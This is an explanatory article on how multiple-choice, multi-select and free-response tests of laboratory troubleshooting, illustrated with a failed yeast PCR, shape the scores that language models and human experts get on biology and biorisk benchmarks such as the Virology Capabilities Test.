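# Multiple-choice and open-ended tests of laboratory troubleshooting

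## Laboratory failures and the ways of testing their diagnosis

Laboratory troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed and what to change or check next. *Teaching troubleshooting skills to graduate students* (Partipilo, Gao and colleagues, 2024) calls it an essential skill for any researcher and says that PhD students rarely get formal training in it. Since about 2024, research groups and AI companies have also tested this skill in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by giving them descriptions of failed experiments and marking their answers. The scores are used to judge both how useful a model would be to scientists and how much it might help someone misuse biology.

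Many of these tests give the model a list of candidate answers to choose from, which a scientist at the bench doesn't have. How much this matters depends on which parts of troubleshooting the test-taker can skip because of the list.

### The steps of troubleshooting

Most research on troubleshooting concerns people who repair machines. Jonassen and Hung (2006), in *Learning to Troubleshoot*, review several ways of dividing up the work. One of them has four subtasks: describe the problem, generate causes, test them, evaluate. *The role of modeling in troubleshooting* (2015), which deals with electronics in physics teaching, also has four, but ends with finding a solution and verifying it. The authors draw the lines in different places. For laboratory work their schemes come to roughly five steps:

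1. Notice the anomaly, that is, see that the result differs from what the experiment should have given.
2. Generate possible causes. The set of causes that a person or model considers is the hypothesis space.
3. Weigh the evidence already at hand for and against each cause.
4. Choose a discriminating check, meaning a further test whose result would differ according to which cause is the true one.
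5. Repair the fault, and confirm that the experiment now works.

In practice, people repeat this loop several times, and experienced people skip parts of it. Jonassen and Hung describe a car mechanic who found a faulty air-flow meter after two questions, because that part often fails in that type of car. They also cite evidence that troubleshooters, including experts, tend not to question their first picture of a problem. Someone who misses a cause at step 2 may therefore not consider it later.

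A test-taker can do well on one step of troubleshooting and badly on another, which a single overall score would hide. *LabRobFail* (2026), a test built on laboratory robot failures, scores several steps separately. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that reads images, was right 59.5% of the time on detecting a failure, 35.9% on classifying it and 5.6% on locating the moment it happened. These figures are not directly comparable, because some of the questions may be easier to guess than others.

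### A PCR with no band

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough of it to study. The scientist mixes the DNA from a sample (the template) with an enzyme that builds DNA (the polymerase), DNA's chemical building blocks, and two primers, short synthetic pieces of DNA that match the ends of the chosen stretch. A machine then repeatedly heats and cools the mixture. As the National Library of Medicine's *The Polymerase Chain Reaction* explains, high heat separates the two strands of the template, a lower temperature lets the primers bind, or anneal, and a higher one lets the polymerase extend them into new strands. Thirty or forty of these cycles can yield more than a billion copies, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI).

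To see whether the copying worked, the scientist loads the product into a small well at one end of a gel, a thin slab of jelly. An electric field pulls the DNA through the jelly, and short pieces travel further than long ones. A dye makes the DNA glow under ultraviolet light, so many copies of one length show up as one bright band. One lane holds a "ladder" of pieces of known length, and Modern Biology's *Polymerase Chain Reaction* explains how to estimate the product's length by comparing its band with the ladder.

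Suppose a student extracts DNA from baker's yeast and runs a PCR that should give a band for DNA 500 base pairs long. The ladder is clear, but the lane with the yeast sample is empty. The student has also run two controls. The positive control has the same primers and reagents but contains yeast DNA that has worked before, and it gives a bright band at 500 base pairs. The negative control has water in place of DNA and is blank, as it should be.

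Published protocols often include advice for this situation. *Protocol for marker-free genome editing in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* attributes an empty lane to the wrong amount of template or to missing or expired reagents. *Palindromic sequence-targeted (PST) PCR*, which covers a more specialised method, lists poor primer design first and suggests a control reaction with template and reagents of proven quality. The student already has such a control, which rules out many causes, because a missing enzyme or a wrong temperature would have spoiled it too. *A quantitative PCR method for measuring absolute telomere length* also distinguishes failures that affect the controls, for which it lists primers as a possible cause, from those that affect only the samples, for which it lists the quality and amount of DNA.

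The two main remaining explanations are that the sample contains too little usable DNA or that it contains an inhibitor, a substance that blocks the polymerase. *A protocol for characterization of extremely preterm infant gut microbiota* recommends opposite remedies: double the amount of sample in the first case, and dilute the sample tenfold in the second. Doubling the sample when the problem is an inhibitor only adds more inhibitor, so it is worth testing for one first. The student could add a little of the sample to a fresh positive control. If the control's band disappears, the sample contains an inhibitor, and if the band remains, a shortage of usable DNA becomes the more likely explanation.

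### The same failure in five formats

A test writer can turn this failure into a *single-select item*, a question with listed options of which exactly one is correct. The question describes the lanes and asks for the most likely cause: (A) the student left the polymerase out of the reagent mix; (B) the annealing temperature was too high for the primers; (C) the sample carried over an inhibitor; (D) the gel contained no dye. The answer key, or the answer counted as correct, is C. The positive control rules out A and B, and the visible ladder rules out D. Too little DNA would be among the first causes to consider at the bench, but it fits the evidence about as well as C, so the writer must either leave it out, as here, or add a fact that excludes it.

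A *multi-select item*, which some sources call "multiple-response", lists statements, any number of which may be correct. The writer could now restore the missing cause and ask which statements fit the results: (1) the sample held too little DNA; (2) the sample carried over an inhibitor; (3) the reagent mix lacked polymerase; (4) a tenfold dilution of the sample might bring the band back. The correct answers are 1, 2 and 4. The test-taker has to judge each statement separately and cannot stop at the most attractive one.

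A *free-response* question describes the same lanes but, without listing possible answers, asks what probably went wrong and what the student should do next. The marker may be a human specialist or a model grader, which is a language model that scores another model's written answers. Either one marks the response against a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A rubric for the yeast PCR might give points for using the positive control to rule out the reagents as the cause, for naming both remaining causes, and for proposing a check that distinguishes between them.

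An *image question* replaces the description with a photograph of the gel. The test-taker has to match lanes to labels and see which band is missing. The answer can take any of the forms above.

*Protocol repair* starts from a written procedure and asks for the faulty step, the correction, or both. *Operon-S1* (2026), on an AI system for biomedical tasks, describes a version in which the system reads a protocol and a reported failure, then must name the step that caused the failure and the change that fixes it. For the yeast PCR, the writer could plant the fault in the DNA extraction. The genome-editing protocol tells the worker to draw off only the upper layer of liquid, because material from the boundary below it carries over proteins and debris and makes later PCRs fail. An altered version would tell the worker to take the boundary material as well. The test-taker would then have to trace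 an empty lane back to a pipetting instruction many steps earlier.

| Format | Notice | Generate causes | Weigh evidence | Choose a check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-select | Given | Given | Yes | Only if the options are checks | Only if the options are repairs |
| Multi-select | Given | Given | Yes, for every statement | Only if a statement names one | Only if a statement names one |
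| Free response | Given | Yes | Yes | If the question asks | If the question asks |
| Image question | Yes | Depends on the answer form | Yes | Depends on the answer form | Depends on the answer form |
| Protocol repair | Usually given | Within the text | Yes | Rarely | Yes |

In their basic forms, none of the five lets the test-taker run a check and see the result. Partipilo and colleagues built a training exercise at the University of Texas at Austin that does. An experienced researcher presents an experiment with unexpected results, the students agree on one further experiment, and the researcher gives them invented results for it. The students typically get three experiments before they must name the cause. They may not ask whether a particular reagent has gone bad, because only another experiment could answer that.

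### How a real failure differs from a test item

The cause of a real failure may lie outside the written protocol. In one session at Austin, students discussed a cell survival test whose data had far too much scatter. The protocol was correct, but the hypothetical experimenter had been sucking up cells along with the liquid during the washing steps. The group talked for nearly an hour, and their first idea, leaving out the washes, would have added a new source of noise. Somebody with experience of such tests then suggested the likely cause. Partipilo and colleagues also encourage leaders to use contamination, miscalibrated instruments and software bugs as causes. In the yeast PCR, a pipetting error made while following a correct protocol would produce the same empty lane as the altered protocol, but the text would contain no mistake to find.

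A failure may also have several causes acting together. Jonassen and Hung say that troubleshooting problems usually have a single fault, though several can occur at once. *Advancing Diagnostic Skills for Technology and Engineering Undergraduates* argues instead that ill-defined technical problems are likely to have multiple causes. For example, a slightly poor DNA sample and a slightly high annealing temperature might each leave a faint band on their own, but no band when combined. An answer key that lists only one cause cannot represent this combination.

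Sometimes nobody finds the cause of a failure. Partipilo and colleagues distinguish experiments with a known outcome from those in which the right outcome is not known in advance, and place most troubleshooting in research laboratories in the second group. If the student had been looking for a gene that this yeast strain may not have, an empty lane could be a failed PCR or a correct negative result. People also fix problems without diagnosing them. For contaminated yeast transformations, the genome-editing protocol advises replacing the water first and, if that does not help, all the solutions and consumables. Replacing everything may well save the experiment, but it does not reveal which item was contaminated.

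Test writers need clear-cut failures, because a question can't be scored without a known answer. For *LABBench2*, a collection of more than 1,900 biology research tasks, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) had specialists alter real protocols so that the error would cause an "unambiguous negative result", and the model has to return a single important error. They acknowledge that real research can have outcomes that are hard or impossible to verify. Their approach seems hard to avoid, but it means that even the more realistic tests draw on the more clear-cut laboratory failures.

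### Why test makers listed the answers

A computer can mark a multiple-choice answer against a key at almost no cost, and it will give the same mark every time. A written diagnosis needs a reader who knows the subject, and two readers may disagree. Test makers who want to run hundreds of questions on every new model therefore have a reason to prefer multiple-choice questions.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that wants to automate science, released LAB-Bench, the predecessor of LABBench2, in July 2024. It had 2,457 questions in eight categories, one of which, ProtocolQA, covers faulty protocols. In *LAB-Bench*, Rodriques (2024) explained that all the questions were multiple-choice because, for most categories, FutureHouse did not trust models to do the grading. Two years later, Laurent and colleagues described the multiple-choice answers as a concession "to make grading easier".

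Rodriques acknowledged that a model could score above chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing how to reach the answer, by eliminating unlikely options and guessing among the rest. He concluded that wrong options need careful design, and that test makers should validate multiple-choice results by having people grade open answers. LABBench2 has since moved largely to open answers, but Laurent and colleagues recognise that evaluation still depends on the reliability of the grading.

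### Use in biological risk assessment

AI companies run these tests partly for safety reasons. Failed experiments help stop untrained people from carrying out difficult biological work, and a model that diagnoses failures well might remove some of that obstacle. Companies usually compare a model's score with an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same questions under stated conditions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a score below that baseline as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) calls a poor score a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score highly ambiguous.

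Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in June 2025, Ho and Berg also calculated the share of each company's biological risk tests that used closed questions with automatic grading. It was about 40% at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. These percentages come from very few tests: four of ten for Claude Opus 4 (counting four parts of LAB-Bench as one), two of four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four of five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of OpenAI's other two tests was open-ended but also graded automatically, so counting every automatically graded test would put OpenAI at three of four. Ho and Berg see an advantage in closed questions, which allow numerical comparison across companies and over time.

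Epoch AI's count describes the middle of 2025, and later assessments use a wider mix of formats. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, examined pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its question sets used multi-select items or free-response questions graded with a rubric. They included the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 practical troubleshooting questions published in 2025. SecureBio also gave the model tasks that involved software tools, and three specialists spent about 22 hours in conversation with it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) bases part of its biological assessment on BioLP-Bench, an open-ended test in which a model grades attempts to find the mistake in a protocol. Neither assessment repeats Epoch AI's count, and SecureBio is an outside assessor, so they cannot show how much the companies' own shares have changed.

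## How answer options narrow the set of possible causes

### Generating a cause and recognising one

A list of options has its largest effect on the second step of troubleshooting, generating possible causes. The test-taker must think of the cause unaided in a free-response question, but in a single-select question only has to judge which option best fits the evidence. A student who has never thought of the annealing temperature as a reason for an empty lane may still see that it would explain the result when it is listed as an option.

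The clearest measurements of this difference come from medicine, where a diagnosis, like a laboratory fault, is a hidden cause inferred from signs. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve language models on 2,576 medical questions, both with and without answer options. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model did significantly worse. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports a drop for all seven of its models on all five of its question sets. The drop was especially large on one set of dermatology cases, from 79.7% to 44.3%. It also varied a lot within a single model. Qwen3-4B, a small model, lost 54 points on the dermatology cases but fewer than 17 on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions.

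Lucky guesses explain part of such a gap. If every question had four options, and a model knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest, it would score about 63%. That leaves about 19 of the 31 points unexplained. The models may have recognised answers that they could not generate, eliminated weak options or picked up hints from the wording. Strict grading of the free responses could also explain some of the remainder, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found a gap even when it used the most favourable of three graders for each set of free responses. On questions about the news, the average gap ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 21 for GPT-4o mini.

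### The arithmetic of a list

In a single-select item, the test-taker knows that the true cause is one of the options, and this is itself information about the failure.

Write P(h | e) for the probability of a cause h given the evidence e, and O for the set of options. Once the test-taker knows that the cause is in O, every cause outside O has a probability of zero. The probabilities of the listed causes must again add up to one, so the test-taker divides each of them by their sum, a step called renormalisation:

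P(h | e, O) = P(h | e) ÷ (the sum of P(o | e) over every option o in O)

If the student with the empty PCR lane had run no positive control, the reagents and machine settings could still be at fault. In this case, using invented numbers, the probability is 0.30 that the template has degraded into pieces too short to copy, 0.15 that the annealing temperature was too high, 0.05 that the student used the wrong primer, 0.03 that the enzyme had expired, and 0.02 that the mixture lacked magnesium, which the polymerase needs. All other causes together make up the remaining 0.45, with none above 0.30 on its own.

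Suppose also that the band appeared when the student lowered the annealing temperature, showing that the temperature was the cause. A test writer turns the case into a single-select item with four options: annealing temperature, primer, enzyme and magnesium. Their original probabilities add up to 0.25, so limiting the causes to these four raises the probability of annealing temperature from 0.15 to 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 0.60.

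| Cause | No list | Four options, template omitted | Five options, template included | Four options plus "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded template | 0.30 | – | 0.55 | – |
| Annealing temperature too high | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Wrong primer | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Expired enzyme | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Missing magnesium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Other causes, or "none of these" | 0.45 | – | – | 0.75 |

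A test-taker who picks the most probable option chooses the annealing temperature and gets full marks. In free response, the same test-taker, with the same knowledge of PCR, names the degraded template, and the marker counts the answer as wrong.

The free-response mark is not necessarily the accurate one. A degraded template was the better guess from the evidence given, and a mark of zero doesn't show that the test-taker ranked the right cause second. A marker could give credit for any answer that includes the true cause, but this would also reward someone who lists everything that can go wrong with a PCR.

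The list doesn't change the relative probabilities of the causes on it, so the annealing temperature is three times as probable as the wrong primer in every column. But the test-taker's result can depend on which causes the writer leaves out. When the degraded template is on the list, the same test-taker picks it and gets the single-select item wrong as well. Test writers have good reason to omit this kind of cause, like the shortage of DNA in the yeast example, because an item with two plausible answers is unfair. Making the item fair may therefore remove the alternative that makes the real diagnosis hard.

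The formula assumes that the test-taker had already given every option some probability, which is often untrue. For someone who had never thought of the annealing temperature, the list adds a possible cause as well as removing others, so it helps more than the table indicates.

The simple formula also assumes that the list contains no hint about which option is the key. Dropping this assumption means multiplying each P(h | e) by the probability that the writer would have produced this list if h were the key, and then renormalising. If that probability is the same for every option, it cancels out and leaves the simple formula. It differs between options when a writer tends to word correct options more carefully than wrong ones, and a test-taker can then gain marks from the wording without knowing any more about PCR.

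### How people treat an incomplete list

A list with a "none of these" option, like an ordinary checklist, may not include the correct cause. "None of these" should therefore get the total probability of all the unlisted causes, which is 0.75 in the last column of the table. People tend to give unlisted causes too little probability.

In the classic demonstration, *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed experienced mechanics a fault tree for a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts possible faults into branches. One group's tree had seven branches: battery charge, starting system, ignition system, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems. The mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that won't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group did the same with a tree that was missing three of the branches.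 Removing the branches did not make those faults any rarer, so the second group should have assigned all of those cases to "all other problems". But despite their experience with cars, the mechanics were insensitive to what was missing, as were the students whom Fischhoff and colleagues tested.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, describe the result as an incomplete transfer: when a branch is pruned, people move only part of its probability to "all other". Since the estimates have to add up to 100, the rest goes to the specific branches that remain. People therefore do part of what the renormalisation formula describes, even though they have no guarantee that the cause is among those branches.

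Russo and Kolzow tested three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes (availability), they may file a missing cause under one of the remaining branches (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). To separate these, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was and observed people generating causes for themselves. The distinction is useful for laboratory tests because trusting the list is sensible in an examination, where the writer has promised a correct option, whereas failing to think of missing causes would also impair troubleshooting at the bench.

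### Options that lead to a wrong answer

Cueing, the effect of listed options on an answer, has long been a concern in medical education, and Schuwirth and colleagues wrote about it in 1996. Options can lead someone to a correct answer, but they can also draw someone away from one. A technician who would have correctly blamed the annealing temperature may see "the sample contained an inhibitor" among the options and switch to it because it sounds more expert.

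*ClinEdge* (2026), a test built from difficult patient cases, has evidence that answer options can help or hinder AI systems. Seven systems answered six scenarios in both multiple-choice and free-response formats, with the same patient, image and clinical question in each. In 16 of the 42 pairs of verdicts, the system passed in only one format, six times with options and ten times without. On a case of degenerative disease in the neck, one of the seven systems passed the multiple-choice version and all seven passed the free-response version.

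That single case supplied six of the ten, so the study cannot establish that options do more harm than good, even on difficult cases. *ClinEdge* treats the split between the two directions as balanced. Its result is also compatible with the large average drops in accuracy when options are removed from ordinary medical questions, because options can raise a model's average score while misleading it on some questions. For example, if a model scores 80% with options and 50% without, the options may have helped it on 35% of the questions and misled it on 5%.

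### Answers without the question

A direct way to look for hints in the answer options is to show a model the options without the question. If the options contain no hints, the model should do no better than chance.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four openly available models the answer options from three general benchmarks without the questions. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the models scored significantly higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by a version of LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense with four options per question. People wrote the correct options in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed the answers.

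The models might instead have memorized the test from their training data. To check, Balepur and colleagues showed them each question with four blank options, or with the correct answer printed four times, so that only a model that had memorized the right letter could succeed. The scores stayed close to the baseline. Some of the models' success came from guessing the question from the options and then answering it. On one science test, LLaMA-2 reached the correct answer in 43 cases by generating an answerable question, and in 42% of these its question had the same meaning as the original.

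Newer models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, do this more often. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested twelve models, and all scored well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. When the models tried to infer the missing ARC question, they recovered its meaning in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered incorrectly. The researchers argue that options-only success does not always indicate a flaw in the test, because recalling facts and eliminating false statements are skills the test is meant to measure.

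This defence is weaker for troubleshooting. Someone who sees only the options "annealing temperature too high", "wrong primer", "expired enzyme" and "missing magnesium" can tell that the question concerns a failed PCR, and can choose well if they know which of these faults is most common. That is real knowledge of PCR, but the test-taker has not looked at the gel, and weighing the evidence is the one step that all single-select items are supposed to test.

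Other hints have nothing to do with the subject. One question in the 2025 study asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine without seeing the question, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer. The invented PCR item has the same weakness, because three of its options are reagent faults and the correct answer is the only machine setting.

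Biology tests contain such hints too. In WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could be misused, the longest option is correct in 42% of questions, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). In an audit for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), three models all answered the same 405 WMDP-Bio questions (31.8%) correctly without seeing the question text. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on fewer than 2% of four-option questions. Adding options doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on a visual test with ten options per question, achieved without the questions or images.

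A model that can answer from the options alone does not necessarily do so when it also has the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 commonsense questions to detect models that rely on the options even when given the question. They found no sign of this in the twelve models they tested. An options-only score is therefore better evidence about the test than about the model. It gives a rough upper limit on the marks available without reading the question, and the same models would have earned some of those marks by reading it.

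### Replacing the correct option

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. To get the question right, a model has to reject every specific option. On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU, a large public test of academic subjects, and 50% on a set of Spanish university entrance questions that had never been public.

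Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did the same with clinical questions. They sampled 100 questions from MedQA, made the replacement, and kept the 68 in which a clinician found no other option defensible. All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two that the researchers classed as reasoning models, declined least.

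Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the questions would have kept its score, since the clinical facts were the same. The formula supports a version of this argument. If "None of the other answers" replaces the annealing temperature in the four-option PCR item, the remaining three causes have a combined probability of only 0.10, and the new option should get 0.90. The altered item is therefore easier than the original for someone who keeps the unlisted causes in mind. Someone who only compares the options with each other will choose the wrong primer, because it is the most probable of the three remaining causes.

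A score might also fall for other reasons. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that "none of the others" is common in multiple-choice tests but rarely correct, and that models have probably learnt this in training. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on the altered English MMLU questions, far below the roughly 25% expected from blind guessing, which looks more like avoidance of the phrase than an inability to reason. Human examinees may have learnt this too, but the clinical study had no human participants for comparison.

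These models are now old, and newer evidence is more mixed. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5, on medical questions with either the correct option or the clinical context removed, and explicitly invited them to abstain. The best model still chose a specific wrong option about 10% of the time, and the worst about 20%.

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) is closer to the situation at the bench, because the reference diagnosis was missing from the options in 18 of its 70 cases. When the researchers added "None of the above" to every case, GPT-6 Luna chose it in only 4 of those 18, and in none of the 52 cases that listed the correct diagnosis. Another model, Laya, chose it in 9 of the 18 but also in 32 of the 52. A test maker therefore has to report both how often a model fails to choose "None of the above" when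 it is correct and how often it chooses it when it is wrong. It also helps to know whether the model could answer the original question, so *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) calculates a separate score for the altered versions of questions that a model first got right.

Even a correct "none of these" answer is weak evidence that a test-taker can generate the correct cause. In the PCR item, a test-taker could choose it because they believed the template had degraded. The marker would count the answer as correct even though the test-taker had the wrong cause in mind.

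### What carries over to laboratory questions

The same arithmetic applies to any single-select item, whatever the subject, because it follows from the promise that one option is correct. If the controls in a laboratory question already raise the probability of one cause to 0.90, the list of options can add at most 0.10, but it can raise a cause at 0.15 to 0.60 or higher. This suggests that options help most when the evidence is thin and many causes are plausible, which is also when a scientist is most likely to want help.

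The fault-tree result probably applies to laboratory troubleshooting too, because mechanics looking for a fault in a car have much in common with scientists looking for one in an experiment. However, Fischhoff and colleagues did not test any scientists.

None of the experiments above used questions about failed laboratory work, so the size of the gap between formats for such questions is conjecture. WMDP-Bio is the closest in subject, but it tests biological knowledge, so it shows only that biology questions can contain the same accidental hints. Diseases have standard names, and textbooks list them by symptom, which should make a diagnosis easier to generate than a cause such as sucking up cells during a washing step. Laboratory questions without options might therefore be even harder than the medical ones. But a well-written laboratory question often includes controls that rule out most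 of the causes, while a patient's symptoms may leave dozens of diseases open.

Test makers could settle much of this with little extra work. In 2024, Balepur and colleagues recommended that benchmarks publish an options-only score next to the ordinary one. For a laboratory test, that would mean running it again with the questions hidden. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the VCT's questions work with or without options, so the VCT can also be used to compare the two formats.

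### Lists that scientists use

A test that makes a model generate every cause unaided may be less realistic than one that supplies a few suggestions, because real scientists get suggestions too. A virologist at SecureBio recalls that when an experiment failed during their PhD, they often went to several colleagues with pictures of cells or gels, pages from the lab notebook and an idea of what to try next. Some of those colleagues had worked with variations of the technique for twenty years. Protocols also come with troubleshooting advice, like the entries on empty lanes in the PCR protocols described earlier.

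This is a fair objection to treating free response as a copy of laboratory work. But suggestions from a colleague or a manual are not guaranteed to include the true cause. Suppose a manual lists the same four causes as the PCR item: annealing temperature, primer, enzyme and magnesium. For a student who reads it, the probability that the annealing temperature is the cause is still 0.15, and the probability that the cause is not on the list is still 0.75. A student who concludes that the cause must be one of the four makes the same mistake as the mechanics, although that conclusion would be correct and earn marks in a single-select item.

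A manual writer lists the causes that have turned up most often, without knowing what went wrong in the reader's experiment, whereas a test writer starts from the known cause and looks for wrong options that an expert can rule out. Asking several colleagues usually widens the set of possible causes, because they can ask to see the gel and propose a new cause when the old ones don't explain the result.

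A test could imitate the manual more closely. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes a suitable design, though not specifically for laboratory work. The design pools the options from many questions into one long list and deletes the correct answers to a known share of the questions. The model must match each question to an answer or declare that there is none, without being told how often answers are missing. For laboratory work, the pool could hold the causes of a hundred failed experiments. The model would have the kind of help that a long troubleshooting table gives, and would lose marks both for choosing a cause when the true one was missing and for answering that no cause fit when the true one was listed.

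## Items with several correct answers

In a multi-select item, unlike a single-select one, the test-taker does not know how many of the listed answers are correct. The best-known laboratory test in this format is the VCT. In mid-2025 Ho and Berg counted it among the three public benchmarks that AI companies used most often in their biological risk assessments, and it was the only one of the three that models had not largely mastered.

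### How SecureBio built the VCT

SecureBio wanted questions that matter for competent laboratory work and that a web search can't easily answer. It recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and just under six years on average, partly by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society of Virology. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own experiments.

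Other experts then reviewed and edited each question double-blind. SecureBio also had non-experts try the questions with web search, and dropped the ones they could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. Each describes an experimental situation and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

The resulting test is hard and narrow. It covers dual-use virology methods, which serve beneficial research but could also help someone misuse a virus, and some closely related methods. It excludes general molecular and cell biology and a small amount of material that SecureBio judged too hazardous. The questions concern problems that virologists think people are most likely to fail at without experienced guidance, so a low score does not mean that someone fails at most everyday laboratory problems.

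For the expert baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions from their self-declared areas of expertise. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The ban on consulting colleagues removes a normal part of laboratory troubleshooting.

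The experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model in early 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared o3 with each expert on the same questions, which is the fairer comparison, and o3 beat 94% of them. The experts' scores varied a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, about 1.5 times the expert average, but about a quarter of the experts did at least as well.

Models have improved since then. In April 2026, SecureBio measured a score of 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than that of any expert who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored all the experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the next OpenAI flagship. The two-point difference is weak evidence about which model would do better on new questions, because chance alone could move a score near 50% by about five points in either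 direction on a new set of 322 questions.

Extra training in biology does not necessarily raise scores on these items. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained further for the life sciences. In OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matches or beats GPT-5.5 on every biological and chemical risk test except the multi-select virology questions. OpenAI notes that the additional training did not specifically cover virology.

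### All-or-nothing scoring

A VCT item lists 4 to 10 statements, each true or false. The test-taker gets the mark only for selecting every true statement and no false one. In the yeast PCR item described earlier, the true statements were that the sample held too little DNA (1), that it carried over an inhibitor (2), and that a tenfold dilution might bring the band back (4). A test-taker who selects only 1 and 2 scores zero, as does one who selects only 3, the false statement that the reagent mix lacked polymerase.

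Blind guessing rarely succeeds when the test-taker must select every true statement and no false ones. With n statements there are 2^n possible selections, or 2^n − 1 if the test-taker knows that at least one statement is true. In the second case, a random selection is right with probability 1 ÷ (2^n − 1), which is 6.7% for four statements, 3.2% for five and 0.1% for ten. On a single-select item with five options, a guesser has a 20% chance of being right.

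Giving credit only when a test-taker judges every statement correctly also makes scores look low. If a test-taker judges each of an item's n statements correctly with probability p, and the judgements are independent, the probability of getting the whole item right is p^n, so p = score^(1/n). For items with five statements, the experts' 22.1% corresponds to about 74% of statements judged correctly, and o3's 43.8% to about 85%.

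The table shows the same calculation for other scores and lengths. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which tracks VCT results.

| Test-taker | VCT score | p if n = 4 | p if n = 5 | p if n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists (average) | 22.1% | 69% | 74% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 76% | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 78% | 82% | 91% |
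| o3 | 43.8% | 81% | 85% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | 83% | 86% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 52.0% | 85% | 88% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 86% | 88% | 94% |

o3 scored twice as high as the experts. Assuming five statements per item, this corresponds to judging 85% of statements correctly against the experts' 74%, or making a little over half as many mistakes. Both comparisons are accurate, but the doubled score suggests a larger difference in knowledge.

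A similar difference appears in molecular biology, which is closer to the yeast PCR. SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test uses the multi-select format for common techniques such as bacterial transformation (getting bacteria to take up DNA). Zhang and colleagues report an average score of 32.5% for experts, and SecureBio reports about 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With five statements per item, those scores would correspond to judging 80% and 90% of statements correctly.

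All these percentages depend on the doubtful assumption that judgements of the statements within an item are independent. In the yeast item, statements 2 and 4 are linked, because someone who suspects an inhibitor will also expect dilution to help. Mistakes are therefore likely to cluster in the items that a test-taker doesn't understand. In an extreme case with five statements per item, a model that fully understood 42% of the items and guessed at random on every statement in the rest would score 43.8%, the same as o3, with only 71% of its judgements correct. A model that made exactly one mistake in every item it failed would reach the same score with 89% correct.

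### Partial credit

Zhang and colleagues also scored multi-select answers by edit distance, which distinguishes a nearly correct answer from a completely wrong one. The distance is the number of statements a marker would have to add or remove to make the answer match the key, so a perfect answer scores zero.

In the yeast item, selecting statements 1 and 2 gives a distance of 1, because only statement 4 is missing. Selecting statements 1, 2 and 3 gives a distance of 2, because statement 3 is wrong and statement 4 is missing. Selecting only statement 3 gives the maximum distance of 4.

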